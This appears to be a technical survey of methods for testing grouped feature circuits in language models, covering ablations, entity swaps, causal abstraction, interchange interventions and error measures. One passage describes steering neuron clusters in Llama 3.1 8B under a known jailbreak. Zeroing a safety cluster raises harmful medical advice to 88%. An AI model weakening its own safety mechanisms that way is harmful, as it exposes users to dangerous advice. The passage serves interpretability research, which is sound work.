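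Arora and colleagues then set each of 64 clusters to zero in turn. The Dallas results described earlier fit the labels well. Zeroing the "Dallas Texas" cluster made "Austin" much less likely, and zeroing the "capital city first token" cluster made the model answer "Texas". Zeroing a cluster labelled as suppressing southern capitals raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%, which also fit its label.

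The groups can also be checked on other prompts from the same dataset. Ablating "capital city first token" made the state's name the top answer on prompts about California (87.1%) and Georgia (96.5%), so that group does much the same thing each time. (On the Georgia prompt, "Georgia" was already ahead under most other ablations.) The groups for particular places were less consistent. Ablating "Georgia Savannah" left "Atlanta" at 5.5%, compared with 24% to 39% under most other ablations. But ablating "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only slightly below the 93% to 95% typical for other clusters. Given the "Dallas Texas" result, a reader would have expected a much larger drop from a group with that label. Perhaps other clusters also carried the information about California.

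The most practical test used a known jailbreak that makes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful medical advice. Arora and colleagues sorted the relevant neurons into 20 clusters, multiplied each cluster's activations by 0 or 2, and had a language model judge 50 responses for each setting. Without this steering, about 28% of responses were harmful.

Scaling the activations of two of the five reported clusters changed the share of harmful answers. Setting a 13-neuron cluster labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised the share to 88%, while doubling it gave 20%. A 23-neuron cluster that responds to one word of the user's complaint had the opposite effect, with 12% at zero and 90% when doubled. These results agree with correlations across 150 variants of the prompt, where harmful answers tended to be less common when the safety cluster was more prominent (r = −0.70) and more common when the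 complaint cluster was more prominent (r = +0.71).

The other results are harder to reconcile with the clusters' labels. Removing a cluster called "medication safety deflection" cut the share of harmful advice to 0%, although its label and its correlation of −0.57 both suggest that the share should rise. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" raised the share to 56%, although its label suggests a fall. Setting a cluster of 51 neurons labelled "urgent medication reminders" to zero also cut the share to 0%. Arora and colleagues think this cluster handles general instruction-following.

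These mismatches are a good argument for joint interventions, since no description score would have revealed them. They also show that a large effect is not enough to confirm a label. Setting the safety cluster to zero raised the share of incoherent responses from about 5% to 21%, so part of the effect was a loss of general competence.

### Grouping features with probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo group features by how they respond when the prompt changes. A feature active on "is" in the Dallas prompt might detect the word "is", or it might be preparing the model to say whatever comes next. One prompt isn't enough to tell which, so their method, probe prompting, uses a few related prompts.

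1. It keeps the most influential features in the attribution graph until they account for 95% of the total influence.
2. A language model writes four or five short probes about the concepts in the prompt, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
3. The method records where each feature is most active in each probe and condenses the results into a few summary numbers.
4. Fixed rules assign the feature one of four roles and a name. Features with the same role and name form a group.

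A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of probes counts as a detector for that word. One that peaks on several related content words counts as a concept feature, and one that is active almost everywhere counts as a relationship feature. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks on function words such as "is" or "the" counts as a "say" feature and takes its name from a content word within seven tokens. One feature in the Dallas graph peaked on "is", "the" and "as" across the probes, but always just before the word "capital", so its name under these rules is "Say (capital)".

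Anyone can check why a feature ended up in its group, which is harder with spectral clustering or a language model's judgement. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, since Birardi and Paulo tuned them on pilot graphs, but shifting each of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the roles of at most 1.5% of features. Across 82 prompts, the groups averaged 0.89 for completeness and 0.69 for replacement. The Dallas graph is below average on both, at 0.83 and 0.53.

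### Swapping one entity for another

Birardi and Paulo test the groups by swapping entities. For a swap from Indiana to Minnesota, they suppress the groups for Indiana's city, state and capital with a factor of −2 and add the corresponding groups from the Minnesota graph, multiplied by 20. The swap is a hit if the model then gives "Saint Paul" instead of "Indianapolis". Attention can change during the test, so the result doesn't depend on the frozen patterns that favour direct edges.

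This test is more demanding than ablation because the model has to give a particular new answer. Some failures also show what is wrong with a group's label. When the researchers amplified the "company" groups for Oculus, the model output "Rift", a product name, instead of the founder's name. The groups apparently represented the product more than the company. Similarly, a swap to Kansas produced "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of the state capital.

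They ran 44,596 interventions covering state capitals, authors of books, founders of companies and first names of painters. One appendix includes a fifth domain, so the main results may not use every run. They compared the swaps with two kinds of control. The matched random control uses the same number of features in each layer as the real groups, but all from outside any group related to the concepts. The influence-matched control uses the most influential features in each graph, whatever their labels, adding features until their total influence equals that of the real groups.

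| Domain | Pairs | Groups: hits | Matched random: hits | Influence-matched: hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

A few of these figures conflict with others in the paper. For state capitals, an appendix gives random sets an average hit rate of 4.6%. The best of three sets cannot do worse than the average set, so the 0.7% reported for the best of three must come from a different scoring rule or an error. If 4.6% is right, the best of three would hit between 4.6% and 13.8% of pairs before any search over steering factors, which is still far below 72.8%. For products, the influence-matched comparison gives the real groups 50.0% instead of 41.7%, and the counts behind it fit 90 pairs better than the stated 132. For paintings, the influence-matched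 figure of 7.1% covers only 56 pairs. The real groups hit 16.1% of those pairs, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

The definition of a hit also varies. In the main text, a hit means that the first piece of the target word appears in the model's continuation, while in an appendix several looser matches count, including any content word of the answer. Birardi and Paulo apply the same rule to the controls, so the choice of definition probably affects the absolute rates more than the gaps.

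At the default settings, the random controls removed the original answer in 74% to 88% of cases, more often than the real groups did in three of the four domains. Any large enough disturbance can remove an answer. These interventions also amplified features by a factor of 20, so they were probably more disruptive than setting one small cluster to zero. Even so, a drop in the original answer after ablation is weak evidence for a group's label unless a matched random set produces a smaller drop.

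Birardi and Paulo also compare their automated groups with human-made ones, but only for swaps to Dallas, the one graph in the set with a public human annotation. In swaps from the other 49 states, the automated groups redirected the model to "Austin" in 40 cases and the human groups in 38, a difference too small to rank them. The human groups needed far fewer features, with an average of 4.0 amplified at a time compared with 96.5 for the automated groups. Both conditions used the automated groups to suppress the original state, so the comparison tests the human groups only on amplifying the new one.

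The comparison also includes a control, which had 0 hits out of 49. It is called random in the main text, but according to the appendix it uses the features from the human annotation with their labels shuffled. If the appendix is right, the control is more interesting, because it keeps the features and changes only how they are grouped.

### How much the search contributes

Sceptics can fairly object that these hit rates are the best of many attempts. Each entity has three kinds of group: the input (such as the city), the intermediate step (the state) and the answer (the capital). The researchers tried all seven combinations and counted a hit if any of them worked. When a swap failed at the default factor of 20, they tried a grid of factors from 0.1 to 20, and then up to six more. The appendix reports enough to separate the effects of the two searches:

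| Domain | All three groups, default factor | All three groups, searched factor | Best combination, default factor | Both searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 31.4% | 43.1% | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Books | 6.7% | 15.6% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Products | 23.5% | 25.8% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Paintings | 4.4% | 11.1% | 13.3% | 18.9% |

In the first three domains, the choice of which groups to move together matters much more than the choice of factor. For books, moving the groups for the book and its author together gave 66.7%, but adding the group for the character in the prompt reduced this to 5.6%. Features that represent what the model has just read seem to interfere with a new answer.

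Birardi and Paulo reply that the controls received a comparable search. Each random result is the best of three random sets, with the same search over steering factors, and the influence-matched sets received the factor search too. This answers the worry about factors. Even without any choice of combination, the groups do better than the random sets in every domain: 43.1% to 0.7%, 15.6% to 0.0%, 25.8% to 7.6% and 11.1% to 1.1%. This comparison favors the random sets, because they get three draws.

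But neither control allowed a choice among combinations. Each random set had to be moved as a whole, while tests of the real groups could omit any group that interfered. The rates of 72.8% and 77.8% therefore have no comparable control. One way to avoid this problem is to fix the combination in advance. Always using the intermediate and answer groups, with the default factor, gives 43.6% for state capitals, 66.7% for books, 34.1% for products and 1.1% for paintings. These are better estimates of what a reader could achieve without trial and error, although the researchers identified this combination only after seeing the results.

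An earlier version of the Dallas experiment shows how much the choice can matter. It applied the automated labels to the most influential features and chose among combinations in the same way as for the automated groups. The top 21, 100 and 200 features then succeeded from 63%, 69% and 82% of the other states, the last matching the automated groups' rate. When Birardi and Paulo removed the labels and combinations, the rates fell to 6%, 12% and 2%. They consider the second version fair because the first used their labels. But the second also removed the search over combinations for the influential features while keeping it for the groups, so it cannot show whether the labels or the extra attempts made the difference.

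The shuffled labels are the best evidence on this point. According to the appendix, the shuffled groups went through the same seven combinations and the same search over factors as the real ones but never produced a hit. So the extra attempts were not enough without the right grouping, at least for these 22 features and this one target. However, the amplified features in the shuffled groups carried less influence than those in the real human groups (0.004 versus 0.014 per swap), which may explain part of the failure. Shuffling the automated groups in all four domains while matching their influence would give a much firmer answer.

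## The view that a grouped graph must be a causal abstraction

On the strictest of the three views, a grouped graph is a claim about an algorithm. The Dallas graph, for example, means that the model works out a state from the city and then finds that state's capital. This leads to many predictions that nobody has checked. The later steps should use the intermediate step's state in the same way, whichever state it is and whichever prompt it came from. Suppressing a group, or swapping one entity for another, tests only a few of the changes that a grouped graph describes.

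*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that a neural network's weights and activations already give a complete causal account of it, but a person learns almost nothing from that account. A simpler account is useful only if it is faithful to the complete one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adds that explaining something partly means answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A grouped graph that gives wrong answers to those questions is a poor explanation, even if it is easy to read.

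Matching the network's answers on ordinary prompts is not enough, because a lookup table from cities to capitals would give the same answers as the two-step algorithm. Only an intervention inside the network can distinguish the two. Geiger and colleagues criticize LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input, because it gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave alike, however different they are inside.

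### Two routes to the same answer

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a set of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. We can write both a network (L, for low-level) and a grouped graph (H, for high-level) as causal models. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant.

Comparing the two models takes a pair of translations. One, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the graph, and the other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the graph. There are then two ways to find out what an intervention i does:

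1. Apply i to the network, let it run, and translate the resulting state with τ.
2. Translate i with ω, apply the result to the graph, and let the graph run.

If both routes give the same result for every intervention that ω covers, H is an exact transformation of L:

τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

where Solve gives the values that all the variables take.

The invented "Texas" features from earlier, with weights 2 and 0.5, fail this test if we summarise them by their total activation. Activations of 0 and 1 contribute 0.5 to "say Austin", and activations of 1 and 0 contribute 2, but the total is 1 in both cases, so no single merged weight can reproduce both effects. A merge is exact only if any two sets of activations with the same summary have the same effect on the rest of the graph.

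The requirement covers only interventions that the graph can represent. It covers setting both features in a group, because that fixes the group's value, but not setting one and leaving the other free to respond, because the graph has no separate variable for each feature.

Exact transformation is still too loose a standard for a grouped graph. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement does not show where each high-level variable sits in the low-level model. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example from the hierarchical equality task, in which a system sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether both pairs match or both differ. Their circuit has one part for whether the first pair matches and another that computes the final answer directly from the inputs. No part represents whether the second pair matches, but we can infer that from the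 other two, and rewriting the circuit to include this second comparison gives an exact transformation. After this rewrite, even a simple change to the first comparison corresponds to replacing several rules in the original circuit.

Constructive abstraction excludes cases like this by requiring an alignment, which partitions the low-level variables into one cell for each high-level variable and one cell for the variables that the high-level model ignores. The alignment also includes a map from the values in each high-level variable's cell to the values of that variable. A grouped graph has nearly the same structure, with groups as the cells and summaries as the maps.

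### Pruning, grouping and summarising

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment breaks down into three operations, which correspond roughly to the steps for making a grouped graph:

| Operation | Effect on the causal model | Step in making a grouped graph |
|---|---|---|
| Marginalisation | Removes variables and links their causes directly to their effects | Pruning |
| Variable merge | Turns each cell into one variable, whose value is the list of its members' values | Grouping |
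| Value merge | Treats several values of a variable as the same | Summarising |

They illustrate the operations with a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Of its three hidden units, y₁ is the larger of x₁ − x₂ and zero, y₂ is the larger of x₂ − x₁ and zero, and y₃ is x₁ + x₂. The output is half their sum. For inputs of 5 and 3, the hidden units are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5.

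Marginalising y₃ connects the inputs directly to the output, which becomes ½(y₁ + y₂ + x₁ + x₂) and still equals 5. Pruning a node from an attribution graph also removes the node's contribution, which here would reduce the output to ½(2 + 0) = 1.

Variable merge then combines y₁ and y₂ into one variable with the value (2, 0), without losing information. Finally, value merge reduces this pair to a single bit that records whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and the output rule becomes "return x₁ if the bit is 1, and x₂ otherwise".

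Geiger and colleagues present the final model as a constructive abstraction of the network. The model gives the right output for every pair of inputs, but it fails when we patch the merged variable. With inputs of 10 and 3, the pair (y₁, y₂) is (7, 0). If we copy this pair into the run on 5 and 3, the network outputs ½(7 + 0 + 5 + 3) = 7.5. The simplified model still predicts 5, because its merged variable is a bit that equals 1 in both runs. Summarising the pair by its sum would avoid this error, because y₁ and y₂ have equal weights in the output.

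A researcher who checked the simplified model only on undisturbed inputs would miss this loss. But merging values is not always a loss. If several values have the same effects, the coarser description is better. Geiger and colleagues cite a philosopher's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would wrongly suggest that it would have ignored scarlet.

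### When merging creates a loop

A network computes its layers in order, so its components never form a loop, but groups of components can. The "Texas" group in Hanna and colleagues' Dallas graph has members from layer 4 to layer 20. An early "Texas" feature might feed a "say a capital" feature in layer 10, which might feed a late "Texas" feature in layer 20. Merging the two "Texas" features would then give the grouped graph one arrow from "Texas" to "say a capital" and another coming back.

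The theory allows cycles. Geiger and colleagues note that abstraction generally creates them, even when the original model has none. They define a solution as any set of values that satisfies all the rules at once. A model without cycles has exactly one solution, but a cyclic model can have several or none. Suppose X is 6 when Y is true and 0 when Y is false. If Y is true exactly when X is above 5, there are two solutions: X = 6 with Y true, and X = 0 with Y false. If Y is true exactly when X is 5 or less, there is no solution.

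A cycle is sometimes a sensible description. In another of their examples, the low-level model is bubble sort, which passes repeatedly over a list and swaps neighbours that are out of order. Merging all the passes produces a cyclic model whose solutions are sorted lists. This is a good summary for someone who only wants to know the final result.

A cycle in a grouped circuit causes two practical problems. Geiger and colleagues define interchange interventions only for acyclic models, so the usual test is not available. A single-number summary of the group, such as its total activation, is also very likely to fail. The early "Texas" feature can affect "say a capital", but the late one cannot, because the network has already computed "say a capital" by then. Early and late activations of 1 and 3 therefore have the same total as 3 and 1 but a different effect on "say a capital", so the total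 is enough only if the two features always rise and fall together. The simplest remedy is to split the group into an early and a late "Texas". Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly suggest unrolling cyclic systems in general over time.

### Interchange interventions

To test an abstraction, researchers need interventions on the network and must know what each one corresponds to in the grouped graph. Interchange interventions provide both. We run the network on a base input, but replace one group's activations with those from a source input. We then set the matching variable in the abstract model to its value on the source input, run that model on the same base input, and compare the two outputs.

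Unlike steering by a factor of −1 or 20, the intervention only uses activations that the group actually has on some prompt. It also determines what those activations mean. The "state" group's activations on a prompt about Oakland stand for California, whatever they are, because the algorithm assigns that value to the prompt. If two prompts gave the group identical activations but the algorithm assigned them different states, the abstraction would fail.

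Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests that the abstract model predicts correctly. For a set D of base and source pairs (b, s),

IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[ N(b; G ← G(s)) = A(b; V ← V(s)) ]

where the sum runs over the pairs in D. N(b; G ← G(s)) is the network's output on b when group G has its activations from s, and A(b; V ← V(s)) is the abstract model's output on b when variable V has its value from s. The bracket counts 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is just ordinary accuracy.

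The number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of variables patched at once. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to solve hierarchical equality with three shapes. The task has 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs for patching one of the two intermediate comparisons. Patching both comparisons from separate sources gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations. They verified that the algorithm and the network agree on all of these. For a language model, researchers can only test a sample.

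To apply this to the Dallas graph, we first need a group that can hold more than one state. The "Texas" group cannot, because it contains only the features that are active on one prompt. A "state" group would also need "California" features, "Georgia" features and so on, collected from the graphs of other prompts. Copying this group's activations from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt turns the "Texas" features off and the "California" features on. The grouped graph then predicts "Sacramento". Here are six such tests, with invented results for the network:

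| Base city | Source city | Grouped graph predicts | Network outputs | Hit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Oakland | Sacramento | Sacramento | Yes |
| Dallas | Savannah | Atlanta | Austin | No |
| Oakland | Dallas | Austin | Austin | Yes |
| Oakland | Savannah | Atlanta | Sacramento | No |
| Dallas | Houston | Austin | Austin | Yes |
| Houston | Dallas | Austin | Austin | Yes |

The IIA is 4/6, or 67%, but the last two hits came cheaply. Dallas and Houston are in the same state, so the right answer is the one that the network would have given without any intervention. On the four pairs with different states, the hit rate is only 50%. If q is the share of pairs with equal values, h is the hit rate on the rest, and the network gets every equal-value pair right, then

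IIA = q + (1 − q) · h

A group that had no effect at all would score q. If pairs are chosen at random and all values are equally common, q is only 2% for the 50 states but 50% for a yes-or-no variable. Researchers should therefore report h separately. The equal-value pairs are still a useful test, because if copying the "state" group from the Houston prompt changed the answer on the Dallas prompt, the group would have to be carrying something besides the state.

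The choice of prompts also matters. All the prompts in the table ask for a capital, so a group that carried the answer "Sacramento" would pass the first test, as would one that carried "California". A base prompt asking for the state's largest city would distinguish the two. If the group carries the state, the network should output "Los Angeles".

### Groups as learned subspaces

Early work looked for each variable in particular neurons, as Geiger and colleagues did in 2021 for networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. But trained networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also helps to store other variables, so researchers had to look in linear subspaces instead. By 2023, Wu and colleagues were doing this to compare rival algorithms for how Alpaca, a language model with several billion parameters, judges prices.

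Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two neurons store two binary inputs in a coordinate system rotated by 20°. The inputs (1, 0) give activations of about (0.94, −0.34), and the inputs (0, 1) give about (0.34, 0.94). If we copy only the first neuron's activation from the second run into the first run, we get (0.34, −0.34), which corresponds to no pair of inputs. If we rotate the activations back by 20° before copying, each coordinate holds exactly one input, so copying one coordinate changes only that input.

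In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions k the variable should occupy.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and multiply each hidden state (the list of activations at that layer) by a rotation matrix W.
3. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network continue.
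4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust W by gradient descent to make them agree more often.
5. After training, measure IIA on pairs that were not in the training set.

Here, a group is a k-dimensional subspace, and its members are directions instead of neurons or features. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that, on the hierarchical equality task, researchers could not find the obvious algorithm in a trained network when they treated sets of neurons as variables, but found it after a rotation.

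More recent comparisons have mostly favoured DAS. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. It has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that locate causal variables. DAS did best on the second track, where the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. This is discouraging for attribution graphs, whose groups consist of dictionary features, although transcoder features may behave differently. Later in 2025, a shared task invited new submissions to the benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods that used non-linear functions during training substantially improved the results for locating variables.

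### Can a flexible map find any algorithm?

That improvement may occur because the non-linear methods find variables that rotations miss, or because they are flexible enough to produce the right outputs whether or not the network contains the variable.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to worry about the second. It proves that any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task, if there is no limit on the map between the network's hidden states and the algorithm's variables. Besides some milder conditions, the proof assumes that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that for each possible output, every layer has a hidden state that leads to it. Roughly, the map can then work as a lookup table that identifies the base and the source from their hidden states and substitutes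 a hidden state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts.

Their experiments suggest that such maps can also be found in practice. They used a map that leaves the neurons as they are, a linear map like that of DAS, and a non-linear map built from a small invertible network. On hierarchical equality, the non-linear map gave nearly perfect IIA in every layer, while the linear map gave a substantially lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones. Taken alone, the linear result looks like a finding about where the network keeps its variables. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

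The result was even starker for language models, which had to name the person who receives something, as in the sentence about John and Mary. The algorithm had one variable for the order of the names. The non-linear map reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models from Pythia, a family of open language models. IIA was also high on trained models too small to have learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but with the largest map, IIA was nearly perfect from the start. Since IIA was about as high before the model learned the task as afterwards, it cannot show how the model does the task.

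The best reply is to test whether the map generalises. Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, and they describe that map as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. Maps for random networks still did well on held-out sentences with familiar names, so held-out names are a much better test. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that these questions are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

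Another reply is to restrict the maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of admissible translations, so for them a claim that a network implements an algorithm is incomplete until we name the class. Linear maps are the usual choice, and in the Pythia experiment the linear map's IIA rose roughly as the model's ability did. Geiger, Harding and Icard also knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although researchers have found such variables in small recurrent networks. But Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot formally justify preferring the linear result. In some cases even the linear map scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so the map may have partly learned the task itself.

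### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the maps to linear ones does not fully solve the problem. A linear map can join two directions that are unrelated in the network, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that steers the output. Patching the property then seems to control the output.

In a simple version of their main example, one number in the hidden state, g, is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and another, n, makes the next verb plural if it is above zero. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so n is −1 for each. We can also describe the hidden state by u = g and v = n − 1.5g. For "the man", u is −1 and v is 0.5. If we copy u = +1 from the sentence about the woman, leave v alone and convert back, n becomes 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 and the verb turns plural. Gender appears to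 control whether the verb is plural only because of the coordinates we chose.

Sutter and colleagues found a map of this kind in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than standard DAS. They also proved a version of the result for pure rotations, under stricter assumptions.

The hypothesis that gender determines verb number is implausible, so they also tested a plausible one from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and the hypothesis is that it uses a variable for carrying the one. If it does, copying the variable's "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They could not find such a variable with rotations, but they could with the slightly more flexible map.

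Further tests suggested that this variable was spurious. Removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces. This is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. However, the researchers could also link the carry signal to changes in the answer of amounts other than 10, which no sensible addition algorithm would need. When they moved points within the subspace, the direction that separated the prompts was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. For subject-verb agreement, which is a real feature, the two directions could line up.

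Some researchers would not count every such case as an error. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion that relied on a direction with no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can use such directions and still be faithful, because the network may represent a variable at an angle to the directions that later layers ignore. Sutter and colleagues accept this possibility and object only when the two directions are causally unrelated. They concede that "unrelated" is hard to define inside a neural network.

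### Why fixed groups are less exposed

Most of these problems come from fitting the map to the answers it should produce. A grouped graph can avoid this if a researcher chooses the groups and their summaries before running any interchange interventions, because the results then cannot influence those choices. A grouping fixed in this way has no fitted parameters, while even a one-dimensional version of DAS fits 4,095 free parameters for a hidden state with 4,096 entries.

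A fixed summary helps because it adds predictions that can fail. According to Sutter and colleagues, DAS is trained only on whether the final output is right, and largely ignores how hidden states translate into the algorithm's intermediate values. If the summary is total activation, by contrast, two sets of activations with the same total must have the same effect, and any pair that doesn't is a failure that even a lookup table can't avoid.

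The protection is only partial, because a researcher who tries many groupings and reports the one with the highest IIA is fitting again, just with fewer options. Picking the best of several combinations of groups, as Birardi and Paulo did with their entity swaps, is also fitting. The remedy is to make these choices on one set of prompts and measure IIA on another with different cities and states. The components themselves may also introduce spurious links. Sutter and colleagues speculate that a sparse autoencoder could learn a single feature that joins a separating direction to an unrelated steering direction. Transcoder features might have the same fault, though their training does not use the algorithm under test.

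Fixed groups also tend to score lower. In the hierarchical equality experiments, the map that left the neurons as they were generally had the lowest IIA, even after a search for the best neurons to use. A low score for a fixed grouping doesn't show that the network lacks the algorithm, because the variables may be spread across the groups in a way that no partition can capture. This matters less when measuring merging loss, because the aim is to find out how well these particular groups predict the network.

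## Error measures and bounds for approximate abstraction

Hardly any grouping of features in a trained network will be an exact abstraction, so in practice we need to measure how far it is from exact. Inexact models can still be useful. Engineers use the ideal gas law, for example, even though it is slightly wrong about every real gas. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) argues that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. Its running example is a model of El Niño that reduces a grid of wind speeds to one variable and a grid of sea temperatures to another. The model roughly predicts the ocean's response to the wind, and the paper aims to define this kind of approximation precisely.

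### The largest gap between two routes

Beckers and colleagues keep the two routes of the exact definition (intervene and then simplify, or simplify and then intervene), but measure the distance between the results instead of requiring them to be equal. For a network L and a grouped graph H,

error(L, H) = max over i and u of d( τ(L(u, i)), H(u, ω(i)) )

where u is the prompt, i is an intervention on the network, and d is a distance between states of the grouped graph. If the error is at most α, then H is an α-approximate abstraction of L, and α = 0 gives back exact abstraction. (The full definition also translates u into high-level terms and uses the most favourable translation. Here both models can start from the same prompt.)

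The two invented "Texas" features from earlier, with weights 2 and 0.5 and a merged weight of 1.625, show how this works. Let d be the difference between the true and predicted contributions to "say Austin":

| Activations set to | True contribution | Merged graph predicts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 6 and 2 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1.625 | 1.125 |
| 3 and 0 | 6 | 4.875 | 1.125 |
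| 1 and 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3 |

The error over these five interventions is 3. If we also allowed activations of 2 and 6, the error would rise to 6, so the figure means little unless the researcher states which interventions it covers.

Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of d open because the right choice depends on what the researcher cares about. In the Dallas graph, a distance that counts only the final answer assigns no error to a wrong value for "Texas" as long as the model still outputs the right capital. But they object to measures that only count differences between two causal graphs, such as the number of mismatched edges, because these don't measure how far apart the predictions are.

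### Interventional consistency error

Many causal models predict probabilities instead of single values, so comparing them requires a distance between probability distributions. Eigil Rischel and Sebastian Weichwald developed a measure for this case, the interventional consistency error. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) explain it with a small medical example in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*.

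In Lab A's model, smoking causes tar deposits, which cause lung cancer. Tar deposits form in 80% of smokers and no non-smokers. The chance of cancer is 40% with tar and 10% without, so making someone smoke gives them a 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% chance of cancer, compared with 10% for a non-smoker. In Lab B's simpler model, smoking directly affects a health index, which equals 1 for 80% of smokers and 60% of non-smokers. The abstraction drops tar and matches cancer with an index of 1.

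To compare the labs' distributions, p and q, the measure uses the Jensen-Shannon distance:

JSD(p, q) = √( ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m) )

Here m is the average of p and q, and KL(p, m) = Σ p ln(p/m) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and √ln 2 ≈ 0.83 (or 1 with base-2 logarithms) when they have no outcome in common. It is about 0.385 for non-smokers (10% against 60%) and about 0.336 for smokers (34% against 80%). The interventional consistency error is the largest such distance over all the interventions considered, so here it is about 0.385.

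### A model with no error and no content

Suppose Lab A instead simplifies its model to a single variable with only one possible value. Both routes now end at that value with certainty, so the error is 0. This model scores better than Lab B's, even though Lab B's still includes the fact that smoking raises the risk. A researcher who chose a grouping only by minimising this error could end up with a single variable that carries no information.

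The empty model shows no error because the measure compares the two routes in the high-level model's own terms, which are empty. A researcher can avoid this problem by fixing in advance what every graph must predict, such as the next token. The merging loss already avoids it, because the grouped and ungrouped graphs are evaluated on the same tests.

Zennaro and colleagues respond by adding measures that also translate from the high level back to the low level. Several low-level values usually share one high-level value, so this translation spreads the probability evenly among them. Together with the original error, this gives four measures:

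| Measure | Intervention starts at | Results compared at |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | Low level | High level |
| Interventional information loss | Low level | Low level |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | High level | High level |
| Interventional superresolution consistency | High level | Low level |

Interventional information loss is provably at least as large as each of the other three error measures, so if it is low, the others are low too.

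The empty model no longer gets a perfect score. Its single value translates back to a 50% chance of cancer for everyone, which is a distance of about 0.319 from the true 10% for non-smokers. Lab B's information loss is still 0.385 because its translations only relabel values, so the empty model scores better by this measure too. Lab B's model is so badly calibrated that predicting 50% for everyone is closer to the truth, so we should not expect any measure of predictive error to give it a better score for getting the direction right.

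Information loss does make a difference when there is a summary to choose. In a simulation, Zennaro and colleagues reduced two symptoms, coughing and fatigue, to one health index with two values. They searched all the possible summaries, along with three candidate models of how smoking affects the index, once for the lowest consistency error and once for the lowest information loss. They then used each result to predict car accidents, which depend on the symptoms:

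| | Lowest consistency error | Lowest information loss |
|---|---|---|
| Index is 1 when a patient has | Both symptoms or neither | Both symptoms |
| Error on the chosen measure | 0.029 | 0.160 |
| Index is 1, non-smokers (detailed / simple model) | 60.7% / 60.0% | 41.3% / 49.8% |
| Index is 1, smokers (detailed / simple model) | 79.7% / 79.7% | 68.1% / 79.9% |
| Predicted accidents, non-smokers (true value 67.9%) | 25.6% | 42.7% |
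| Predicted accidents, smokers (true value 76.6%) | 34.1% | 68.0% |

Minimising the consistency error produced an index that the simple model predicts almost perfectly, but the index groups the healthiest patients with the sickest. Similarly, the summary of a group of features might be easy to predict but correspond to nothing a reader could name.

The best measure for a grouped circuit depends on how we will use the circuit. Consistency error is enough if we only want to predict the groups' values. Information loss is the better guide if we want to rebuild the members' activations from a group's summary and put them back into the network. For the "Texas" features, a total of 4 would translate back to 2 and 2 on average, giving a contribution of 5 instead of the true 6.5.

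### Adding up errors along a pipeline

Researchers usually simplify a circuit in stages, and it would be convenient to bound the total error from the error of each stage. Suppose we prune a network's graph and then merge what is left. For any intervention, there are three results to compare:

- A: run the network, then simplify the result to the level of groups.
- B: run the pruned graph, then simplify its result to the level of groups.
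- C: run the grouped graph.

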